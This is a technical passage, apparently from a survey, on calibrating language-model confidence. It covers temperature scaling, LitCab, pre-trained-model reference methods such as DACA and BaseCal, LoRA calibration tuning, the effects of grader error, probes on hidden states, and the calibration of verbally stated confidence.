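Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 2 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, in the same order. The order is the same at every temperature because

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/\tau},$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when $z_i$ is greater than $z_j$. A higher temperature only brings the ratio closer to 1.

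The top token therefore never changes, so greedy answers stay the same, but sampled answers may change. In the example, the chance of drawing the top token falls from 67% to 51%. An operator who samples can avoid this by generating the answer at the old temperature and using the new temperature only to compute the confidence.

The method became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and fastest of several corrections, and often the most effective. A developer fits the temperature by minimising the average of $-\log p$ over a set of labelled questions, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct option. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this has exactly one best solution if the model makes at least one mistake on the set. If it makes none, the average keeps falling as the temperature approaches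 zero, and the fit makes the model completely certain of every answer. This can happen with a small set of easy questions, so they suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

A correction with more parameters could replace the scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. But Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top choice, apart from variants that also add the same number to every score, which the softmax cancels. A developer who wants more flexibility has to make the correction nonlinear or apply it only to answers the model has already written.

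### One temperature on a yes-or-no judgement

In a self-judgement there are only two scores, and the confidence depends on the gap between them:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, an answer with a gap of 3 gets a confidence of 0.95 and an answer with a gap of 1 gets 0.73. At a temperature of 4, these become 0.68 and 0.56. The answer with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature, so AUROC stays the same. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports this pattern for models that judged whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered Gemma-31B's ECE and Brier score, but AUROC barely changed and every wrong verdict stayed wrong.

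A temperature also can't move a confidence across 0.5. Suppose a model judges whether each of its answers is right and always leans towards "yes", but only 30% of them are right. Every confidence stays above 0.5, so the ECE stays above 0.2. Platt scaling fixes this by fitting a shift as well as a scale. Temperature scaling is the special case where the shift is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The shift can turn a "yes" into a "no", but this is harmless because the user receives the answer, not the verdict. If the fitted scale is positive, the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

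With more than two options, a single temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, though it keeps the order of the options within each question. Suppose one question has scores of 2, 0, −18 and −18, and another has 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their top options have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.73 and 0.71, because three other options gain probability in the second question and effectively only one does in the first. AUROC on multiple-choice tests can therefore change a little, but nothing in the method makes it increase.

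### A temperature for each token

A single temperature fitted to every token in a response can leave the few tokens that contain the answer overconfident. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's final hidden states. All the scores at one position share a temperature, so their order doesn't change and greedy decoding still produces the same answer. But different answers get different temperatures, so the method can change how answers rank by confidence and might raise AUROC.

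The training data were ordinary instructions with written responses, and "correct" meant that the model's top token matched the next token of the response. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss for a position whose true next token is $y$ is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is } y, \\ -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\sum_i \log p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

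The second line pushes the probabilities towards equality wherever the model's top token is wrong.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ECE on MMLU fell from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270. A full transformer layer, which has about 200 million parameters in a model of this size, predicted the temperatures. A linear version with about 4,000 parameters lowered ECE to 0.140.

The Brier scores are less impressive. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same model was right 32.2% of the time, so always forecasting 32.2% would score 0.218. Adaptive temperature scaling scored 0.264, which is worse, and it also did worse than the constant forecast with the other two models. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the method, since the constant forecast requires knowing the accuracy in advance and the temperatures came from unrelated data. On TriviaQA, Qwen-7B-Chat's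 ECE barely improved, from 0.272 to 0.254.

More recent work found a single temperature better than adaptive ones in at least one setting. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and derived confidence from the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading test, the AUROC of the uncertainty measure was 0.569 without fitting, 0.579 with adaptive temperatures and 0.780 with one fitted temperature. They attribute the difference to overfitting, because a network that sets a temperature for every token can reduce its loss on filler words that don't affect the meaning. A single temperature could change AUROC this much because it changed which responses the model sampled. The final answer came from the largest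 or most probable group, so this procedure can change the answer.

### LitCab

LitCab, by Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, adds a trained linear layer to the scores. If $h$ is the final hidden state at some position, the corrected scores are

$$z' = z + Wh + b.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of width 4,096, $W$ has 131,072,000 entries and $b$ has 32,000. Together they have about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of a 7-billion-parameter model. That is far fewer than full fine-tuning trains, but about 2,000 times as many as a rank-8 adapter on one 4096 × 4096 matrix.

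The layer can raise some tokens' scores and lower others, so it can reorder the tokens. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, and the layer adds −0.8 to the first score and 0.5 to the second, the scores become 1.2, 1.5 and 0, and the second token now ranks first. The answers stay fixed only because Liu and colleagues used LitCab to rescore answers the original model had already written. In models such as Llama, which compute the scores as a matrix times $h$, an operator could merge $W$ into that matrix, but the merged model would write different answers.

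The confidence $\hat p(y \mid x)$ in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the length-normalised probability of its tokens under the corrected scores. For each question, training compares a correct answer $y$ with a set $I$ of incorrect ones:

$$L = \sum_{y' \in I} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat p(y' \mid x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

This is a max-margin loss, which normally stops pushing once the correct answer leads by a set margin. Here the margin is 1, which two probabilities can reach only if one is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so the loss keeps pushing correct answers up and incorrect ones down. It has no term that stops confidence at the true frequency. If the layer can't distinguish between the answers in a group of which 70% are right, the loss is lowest when their confidence is at an extreme rather than at 0.7. Starting from zero weights and stopping training early limit this effect.

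For short answers, the correct examples were reference answers from the datasets, and the incorrect ones were the model's own errors, three per question. The layer could therefore learn partly to recognise the style of the references, which would not help it judge the model's own answers.

LitCab lowered Llama2-7B's average ECE over eight tasks from 0.137 to 0.093. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it lowered ECE from 0.171 to 0.101, and adding temperature scaling lowered it further to 0.083. There is little sign that LitCab ranks answers better than temperature scaling does, though that should be its advantage. In the more confident half of the answers, average accuracy was 45.9% with temperature scaling and 46.1% with LitCab. On TriviaQA, accuracy was lower with LitCab, at 47.8% compared with 50.0%. Most of LitCab's gain seems to come from correcting the confidence scores,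 which takes far fewer than 131 million parameters.

### Borrowing a temperature from the pre-trained model

Since 2025, several methods have used an earlier version of the same model as a reference. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. Post-training tends to make the model overconfident. The post-trained model answers users, so its answers have to stay fixed. The pre-trained model is used only for its confidence, which is often better calibrated, and no one has to grade answers.

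*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced DACA, which fits one temperature so that the post-trained model's option probabilities match the pre-trained model's. It uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option. Including questions on which they disagree can ruin the fit, because no temperature can move the pre-trained model's choice to the top, and the closest match may make all options equally likely.

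*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two averages of the post-trained model's scores for each question, one weighted by the pre-trained model's probabilities and one unweighted. It shows that the best temperature is infinite if the weighted average minus the unweighted one, averaged over all questions, is zero or negative. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an unweighted average of 1. Pre-trained probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a weighted average of 1.5, and the best temperature for that question is about 1.2. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a weighted average of 0.4, so that question pulls the temperature towards infinity.

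Leaving out every question on which the pre-trained and post-trained models disagree discards a lot of data. The median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a medical exam, and 46.7% on MathQA. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight if the pre-trained model, or other pre-trained models of similar size, assigned little probability to the post-trained model's choice. Its ECE on MedMCQA averaged 0.051 over twelve models, compared with 0.067 for DACA.

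Dual-Align, from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, draws on the layers before the output as well. Its inputs are multiple-choice questions without answers and the two models' hidden states at every layer. Applying the output matrix to an intermediate state shows which option the model favours at that depth. On questions where the two models end up disagreeing, their probabilities are nearly identical in the early layers and split sharply at some later one. From that layer onwards, the method measures how evenly the score of the chosen option is spread over the layers, using an entropy $S$. Very confident post-trained models had unusually low values. For each question the loss is

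$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_{\text{post}}(\tau)\bigr) + w\,\bigl(S_{\text{post}}(\tau) - S_{\text{pre}}\bigr)^2,$$

where $w$ is the size of the split. Disagreements thus count mainly through the second term.

The method still produces a single temperature, so the top choice never changes. A temperature fitted with labels shows roughly how well the method could do. On MMLU, the method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for the temperature fitted with labels. Gemma-3-27B's ECE fell from 0.238 to 0.052, the same as with labels. Matching only the final probabilities left the Llama model at 0.103, so most of its gain depended on the layer term.

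The results were weaker for some models. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE only fell from 0.113 to 0.092, and the 7B version's was still 0.094. On MedMCQA, Gemma's ECE was 0.129, nearly twice the 0.069 it reached with labels. The method is designed for multiple choice. For free text, it has to be applied to the model's judgement of its own answer, and a single temperature can't improve how answers are ranked by confidence.

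### BaseCal

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to free text. In the simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, the pre-trained model reads the question and the finished answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. This requires a full second pass through another model of the same size.

BaseCal-Proj avoids the second pass by training a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to the pre-trained model's. The pre-trained model's output layer then turns the mapped states into token probabilities. At width 4,096 the map has about 17 million parameters. Training runs both models on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, together with the post-trained model's own responses, and minimizes the squared distance between the mapped state and the pre-trained model's actual state. The post-trained model still generates from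 its original states, so its answers don't change.

Compared with the best baselines that use no labels, BaseCal-ReEval lowered ECE by 42.9% on average and BaseCal-Proj by 35.3%. The averages hide large differences between datasets, as the ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show:

| Dataset | Own token probability | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | One temperature, fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
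| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the confidence is still off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average. The real pre-trained model does almost as badly, so the projection is not the main problem. A developer without labels could not detect this poor calibration, but a few hundred graded answers from the intended use would be enough to detect it and to fit a temperature.

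On MMLU, the projection has about the same ECE as the labelled temperature but a lower Brier score, 0.150 against 0.202. Because both have so little miscalibration, most of the difference must come from the projection's better separation of right and wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues moved the methods to a different dataset, the ECE of labelled temperatures rose by 0.089 on average, while the projection's stayed about the same.

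Tan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested them and found that confidence from the pre-trained model was poorly calibrated. Its alternative method samples two responses to each training question and fits a rising step function from token probability to the chance that the two agree. This method also needs no labels, but it calibrates confidence to agreement, so a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets high confidence.

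### When the final features do not separate right from wrong

Every method above computes confidence from the final scores or the final hidden states, and this limits how good the confidence can be. Let $q(h)$ be the share of correct answers among those with final features $h$. The split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement then gives, for any confidence computed from $h$,

$$\text{Brier score} \ge \text{average of } q(h)\,\bigl(1 - q(h)\bigr).$$

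If the share of correct answers is the same whatever the features, a correction that uses those features can't beat the constant forecaster's score, even with more parameters or training data. A correction that uses only a single confidence figure can do no better than the best correction that uses the features, because that figure contains no more information than the features it came from.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example of temperature scaling. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature for a model's stated confidence was about 47.9. Applying it narrowed the range of the stated figures from 50–100% to 50–62%, and a stated 95% became about 51.5%. The new figures were less overconfident, but an operator who discarded the least confident fifth of the answers would have discarded the same ones as before.

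The final hidden state may lack the necessary information because it mainly serves to produce the next token. A model may reach the same kind of final state whether it recalls a true fact or a false one it has learned. Earlier layers may still contain signs of uncertainty, which probes can detect and adapters can carry through to the output. But adapters that change the internal features can also change accuracy, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes, while a correction to the finished confidence leaves accuracy unchanged.

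## Training an adapter to predict whether an answer is correct

Calibration tuning, which Kapoor and colleagues developed in 2024, uses a LoRA adapter to change the model's internal features so that the model better predicts whether a finished answer is correct. Averaged over six models, the resulting confidence scores had an ECE of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.716. This AUROC means that the wrong answer had the higher confidence in about 28% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The scores can therefore help decide which answers to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to settle whether a particular answer is right.

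### From a question to a training example

The base model answers each training question by greedy decoding, and a grader marks the answer correct or incorrect. For multiple choice, a program compares the chosen option with the right one. For free text, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replied yes or no. A program that searched for the reference inside the model's answer would be simpler, but it would mark "Daoism" incorrect when the reference is "Taoism". It would also mark "a bank run" correct when the question asks for the name for moving quickly on foot and the reference is "run".

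The question, the answer and a fixed query then form one training example. For the question about the third president, the answer "James Monroe" would be followed by the query "Is the proposed answer correct?" and the options "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". The answer is wrong, so the target is "i". Training updates only the adapter, and the loss compares only the two option tokens, so the probability the model gives to other words doesn't affect it. When the system is in use, the confidence is the probability of "ii" divided by the combined probability of "i" and "ii", which is the self-judgement readout.

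The last step fits one temperature on graded answers not used in training. A temperature can't change the ranking of yes-or-no judgements, so any gain in AUROC must come from the adapter.

### Why log loss leads to calibrated confidence

The labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", yet the adapter learns to give values such as 0.7. This follows from the loss, which is $-\log c$ if the answer is correct and $-\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong, where $c$ is the confidence. Take a group of answers that the adapter can't tell apart, so that all of them get the same $c$, and let $q$ be the share that is correct. The average loss in the group is

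$$L(c) = -q \log c - (1-q)\log(1-c),$$

and its derivative is

$$L'(c) = \frac{c-q}{c(1-c)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $c$ is below $q$ and positive when $c$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $c = q$. If 70% of the group is correct, the average loss is 0.611 at a confidence of 0.7, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. For such a group, LitCab's margin loss is instead lowest at one of the extremes.

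Log loss also falls when the adapter better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If it finds a feature that splits the same group into halves that are 90% and 50% correct, and gives each half the matching confidence, the average loss falls from 0.611 to 0.509. Squared error has the same two properties, and the choice between the losses may matter little in practice. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe with each loss and got similar calibration and AUROC.

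The derivation assumes that each group contains many answers. An adapter with enough freedom can learn to recognise individual training answers. Each group then has one member, $q$ is 0 or 1, and the loss is lowest when the adapter is completely certain. Calibration tuning gave the adapter many chances to learn this, since it trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about sixteen passes over a set of 20,000.

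### What grading errors do to the target

The adapter learns how often the grader approves of an answer, which may differ from how often the answer is correct. Let $m$ be the share of right answers that the grader fails and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. In a group where a share $q$ is really correct, the confidence with the lowest loss becomes

$$q' = q(1-m) + (1-q)f.$$

| Share really correct | Grader fails 10% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones | Grader passes 20% of wrong answers | Grader fails 20% of right answers |
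|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Balanced grading errors pull confidence towards the middle, while a lenient grader raises it and a strict one lowers it. If each error rate is the same for all answers and the two rates add up to less than 1, the order of the groups doesn't change.

Temperature scaling won't reliably remove this distortion, because the same grader usually marks the held-out answers too. Testing with that grader won't reveal the distortion either. An adapter that reports 0.86 for the first group in the table would look perfectly calibrated, even though users would find 95% of those answers correct.

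To measure how large such errors might be, Kapoor and colleagues graded a LLaMA-2 13B chat model's answers in five MMLU subjects by hand. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of the model's accuracy differed from theirs by 8.7 percentage points, GPT-4's by 4.5, and the estimate from searching for the reference text by 16.8. The share of misgraded answers may be higher, because a wrong answer marked right cancels out a right answer marked wrong when accuracy is calculated.

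The errors also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 14.8 points in anatomy but only 2.3 in philosophy. Such variation can damage the ranking as well as the calibration. If the grader is too generous in anatomy, for example, the adapter will learn to rank anatomy answers above equally reliable philosophy answers. Grading a few hundred answers by hand across the subjects would show how large the errors are and whether the grader is too generous or too strict.

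*Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes a replication of calibration tuning that tried to avoid grading errors by keeping only the answers on which three automatic graders agreed. This makes the labels more accurate but changes the mix of answers, which may have biased the adapter's confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 similar answers are right, but the graders agree on only 30 of them because the others are worded differently from the reference. If the graders also agree on 36 of the 40 wrong answers, 45% of the 66 remaining answers are right, and the adapter learns a confidence of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.60.

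### Probe, adapter and prompt

The main experiments used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets covering science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and similar tasks, and held out 2,000 examples to set the temperature. The adapters had rank 8, and each training run took one to three days on four GPUs. The tests used MMLU, which was not among the training datasets, both in its usual multiple-choice form and as free text without the options.

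They compared three ways to produce the confidence. A probe, here a small neural network, took the final-layer features of the frozen model as input. "LoRA" used the same kind of network but also trained an adapter, so the features could change. "LoRA + Prompt" dropped the extra network and trained the adapter to choose between "no" and "yes" after the written query.

The probe beat the untrained readouts on multiple choice, but good results on free text required an adapter, and LoRA + Prompt did best there. LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the trained models, ranked its free-text answers much better than prompting alone did on any model in the comparison, including the newer LLaMA-3 models. Among the untrained methods, sampling ten answers and grouping those with the same meaning gave good calibration but poor ranking. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods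 but was still poorly calibrated after temperature scaling.

The probe may be weak on free text because the frozen final-layer features of these models seem to have added little information beyond the text itself. A classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are computed without access to the answering model's internal state, did about as well as the probe.

The written query probably helps because it gives training a better starting point. A LoRA adapter initially leaves the model unchanged, so LoRA + Prompt starts with whatever ability to judge answers the base model already has. A new classifier starts from random weights and has to learn to recognize correct answers from the graded set alone.

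*Calibration-Tuning*, the group's earlier paper, gives exact figures for LLaMA-2 7B on multiple-choice MMLU. Kapoor and colleagues had first trained the model to follow instructions.

| Source of the confidence | ECE |
|---|---|
| Option probability, uncorrected | 0.227 |
| Option probability, temperature fitted on other datasets | 0.310 |
| Option probability, temperature fitted on MMLU training questions | 0.125 |
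| Classifier on frozen final-layer features | 0.203 |
| Self-judgement, untrained | 0.153 |
| Self-judgement after calibration tuning | 0.121 |

The adapter's ECE is only 0.004 lower than that of a single temperature fitted on MMLU questions. But the adapter was trained without any MMLU questions, while a temperature fitted on other datasets made calibration worse than no correction. An adapter therefore improves calibration much less for a developer who has graded answers from the intended use than for one who doesn't, and the reason for the developer with graded answers to train one is better ranking.

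These ECEs are weak evidence of how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. The accuracy of the adapter's yes-or-no judgements is better evidence. They matched the grades on 64.0% of answers, compared with 53.0% before training and 50.7% for always answering "no". So the adapter learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, though with many mistakes. Its judgements remained poor for some free-text subjects, and Kapoor and colleagues attribute the better calibration there to generally cautious confidences.

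### How many graded answers the adapter needs

In the later experiments, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training with smaller graded sets, down to 200 examples, and tested the results on free-text MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat untrained self-judgement and sampling. More examples further improved both calibration and ranking, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. So few examples are probably enough because the base model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the adapter only has to learn to use it for this judgement.

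A developer also needs graded answers for testing. If a perfectly calibrated model with confidences all near 0.5 were tested on 1,000 answers in ten equal groups, its ECE would be about 0.04 by chance alone. With a test set of this size, a developer can show that calibration tuning repaired a large error, but can't reliably distinguish an ECE of 0.03 from one of 0.01.

The choice of questions for the graded set also affects calibration. In *Calibration-Tuning*, using the same datasets for instruction training and confidence training gave an ECE of 0.132, while using different datasets gave 0.121. A plausible reason for this small difference is that a model does unusually well on questions it has already trained on, so its grades on them overstate how often it will be right on new ones.

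### What the penalty does

The full training loss includes the Jensen-Shannon penalty on changes at the answer tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct verdict}) + \kappa \, \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{base}}, p_{\text{tuned}}).$$

The weight $\kappa$ was 1 in the earlier paper. Kapoor and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in both directions and found that neither worked as well.

Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. One possible explanation is overfitting. Suppose half of a model's answers belong to a group that is 80% correct and half to a group that is 60% correct, and the adapter gives exactly these confidences. If it then learns to quadruple every gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, the confidences become 0.996 and 0.835. AUROC doesn't change, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.22.

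Training pushes an adapter that memorises its training answers to exaggerate in this way, because larger gaps keep lowering the loss on answers it already gets right. The penalty doesn't act directly on the "yes" and "no" scores, but the same adapter affects both the answer tokens and the verdict, so having to leave the answer tokens nearly unchanged limits how much it can memorise. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, also attribute the overconfidence of fine-tuned models to overfitting on limited data.

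A different restraint on the adapter has improved calibration in ordinary fine-tuning, where the goal is to do a task better. *Bayesian-LoRA* replaces LoRA's fixed update with a probabilistic one. It reports up to 84% less calibration error with competitive accuracy, though training takes about 20% longer.

A single temperature would be enough if exaggeration were the only problem. In the example, a temperature of 4 restores the original confidences exactly. The ablation does not measure how much of the 0.299 a well-fitted temperature would remove, so a developer who finds the penalty inconvenient should test whether such a temperature can replace it.

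The penalty also has no effect with activated LoRA, because the predictions at the answer tokens never change and so the penalty is always zero. Training an activated adapter requires some other protection against overfitting, such as stopping when the loss on held-out answers begins to rise.

### Why the answers stayed fixed

The answers stayed fixed because the base model wrote them, not because of the penalty. In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues also had the adapted model write the answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0% despite the penalty, so at least 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong. ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.136, perhaps because the adapter had learned to judge the base model's answers and now had to judge different ones.

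The group's published adapters come with matching instructions. The page for calibration-tuning's *Llama-2-13b-hf-ct-choice* says to switch the adapter off to generate the answer, then back on to get the confidence. It warns that answering with the adapter on may reduce both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates.

Kapoor and colleagues would have preferred a single model for both tasks but expected it to be difficult to train, because the grades go out of date as the answers change. Reinforcement learning methods such as DCPO avoid this problem by generating and grading new responses throughout training, but they don't keep the answers fixed.

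### Results on other models and readouts

The Nous Research replication applied the method to Phi-4, a newer model from Microsoft, with about 20,000 examples. Its preliminary result was "not substantially better than baselines". This is weak evidence against calibration tuning, since the post describes unfinished work and the three-grader filter may have distorted the training set. Still, it shows that applying the general method to a newer model doesn't guarantee the gains of the original experiments.

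Krishnan and colleagues used calibration tuning as a baseline for their own method and got poor results from it. They tested Llama-2 7B and 13B on two question-answering datasets, with four uncertainty measures based on token probabilities or sampled answers. Calibration tuning lowered AUROC in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was from 0.640 to 0.560, for a length-normalised probability measure with the 13B model on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions.

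Calibration tuning trains a yes-or-no judgement, which is not among these four measures. The comparison therefore shows that training one readout of confidence need not improve the others and can make them worse, but it doesn't show that the method fails at its own task. An operator who also uses token probabilities should compute them with the adapter off. Krishnan and colleagues' method, which also uses LoRA, trains the token probabilities themselves and raised the same AUROC to 0.726. But the model generates its answers from these probabilities, so training them doesn't keep the answers fixed.

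Probes on frozen features have done better on recent reasoning models than on LLaMA-2. Subhnil and colleagues tested a probe on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using hard mathematics problems. The probe was a small transformer that took as input the hidden states from two intermediate layers at successive steps of the model's reasoning. It was well calibrated even before temperature scaling and had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. CoCal's companion network, which also uses frozen features, scored higher on a different set of mathematics problems.

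These probes had more information available than the 2024 probe, which read one final-layer state after a mostly short answer. A long chain of reasoning contains visible signs of trouble, such as repeated checks and changes of direction. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven simple features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage over this classifier was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states. Neither study included a LoRA adapter, so it isn't known whether one would have done better than the probes.

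A probe with a high AUROC and good calibration can also give high confidence to many wrong solutions. Among the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, the probe gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of those in which one bad step had made it almost impossible to recover. The figure was 47% for those in which the model could still have reached the right answer by continuing differently. The probe could be calibrated overall because most of the solutions were correct.

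These blind spots depend partly on how the probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, but trained it to predict, for wrong solutions, the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. This probe tended to give unrecoverable solutions lower confidence than recoverable ones, whereas the original probe had tended to do the opposite. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the new target may not be the only cause. But the frozen states evidently contained information that the original probe had not used, so a developer with a weak probe could try a different training target before training an adapter.

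## Training the model to state a calibrated number

A person who asks a chat model how sure it is sees the number the model writes, not the output of a probe or a yes-or-no judgement, and small models write almost the same number for most answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, the models stated 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50. Most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

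Fitting a temperature or a similar correction afterwards can't do much when nearly every answer has a stated confidence of 95%. The correction can replace 95% with the model's average accuracy, but almost all answers still get the same confidence. The stated confidences had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, and Cacioli attributes even this limited separation of right from wrong answers to the few answers with lower confidence.

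A model's internal states can contain much more information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the two on Gemma 3 4B with 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a linear probe on the final-layer state at the answer's last token reached 0.805. Training the model to state a better number is meant to close this gap.

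In some models, stated confidence is worse than a probe's estimate only in its calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. The probe and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts came true 70% of the time. A fitted curve that maps 93% to 70% would correct most of this miscalibration without changing the model.

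The wording of the prompt also matters, so a developer should try other prompts before training anything. Cacioli used one short prompt, and larger models with longer prompts have given more varied figures. A new prompt can also make the answers worse. When Cacioli asked for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the accuracy of five of the seven models fell below 5%. The models were told to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had written an answer, which may have led them to skip the question.

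### How a model arrives at the number it writes

When asked for its confidence, a model could work it out by going back over the question and answer, or it could look up an assessment it formed while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second account, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon after which the model wrote its rating. The model's state at the line break can't reflect the instructions, which come later, so any information about confidence there must have formed before the model read them.

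The researchers first replaced the states of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and the stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break in a single layer partly recovered the confidence. They then copied the line-break state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence answer had much less effect, so the line-break state seems to contain information about confidence itself. The same interventions one token later had no effect.

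To trace how information reaches the confidence rating, Kumaran and colleagues blocked individual attention links. With a short prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of cases. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. With the longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. They call the stored assessment the dominant route but allow for others, which is fair because most ratings stayed the same when the link was blocked.

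This helps when training must keep the answers fixed. If the base model's states already contain the assessment when the answer ends, an adapter that is active only after the answer, such as activated LoRA, can learn to read it from those states.

It is less clear what the stored assessment measures. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as well as how fluently it produced the words. If so, stated confidence might contain information about correctness that token probabilities lack.

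A later experiment makes this look less likely. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numbers, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings in words.

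Part of this could arise if the model simply withheld every answer below some stated confidence, which would produce the same pattern even if the confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted whether the model would give the answer, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. At least on these tests, the variation that token probabilities don't explain seems to reflect mostly how readily the model commits to an answer.

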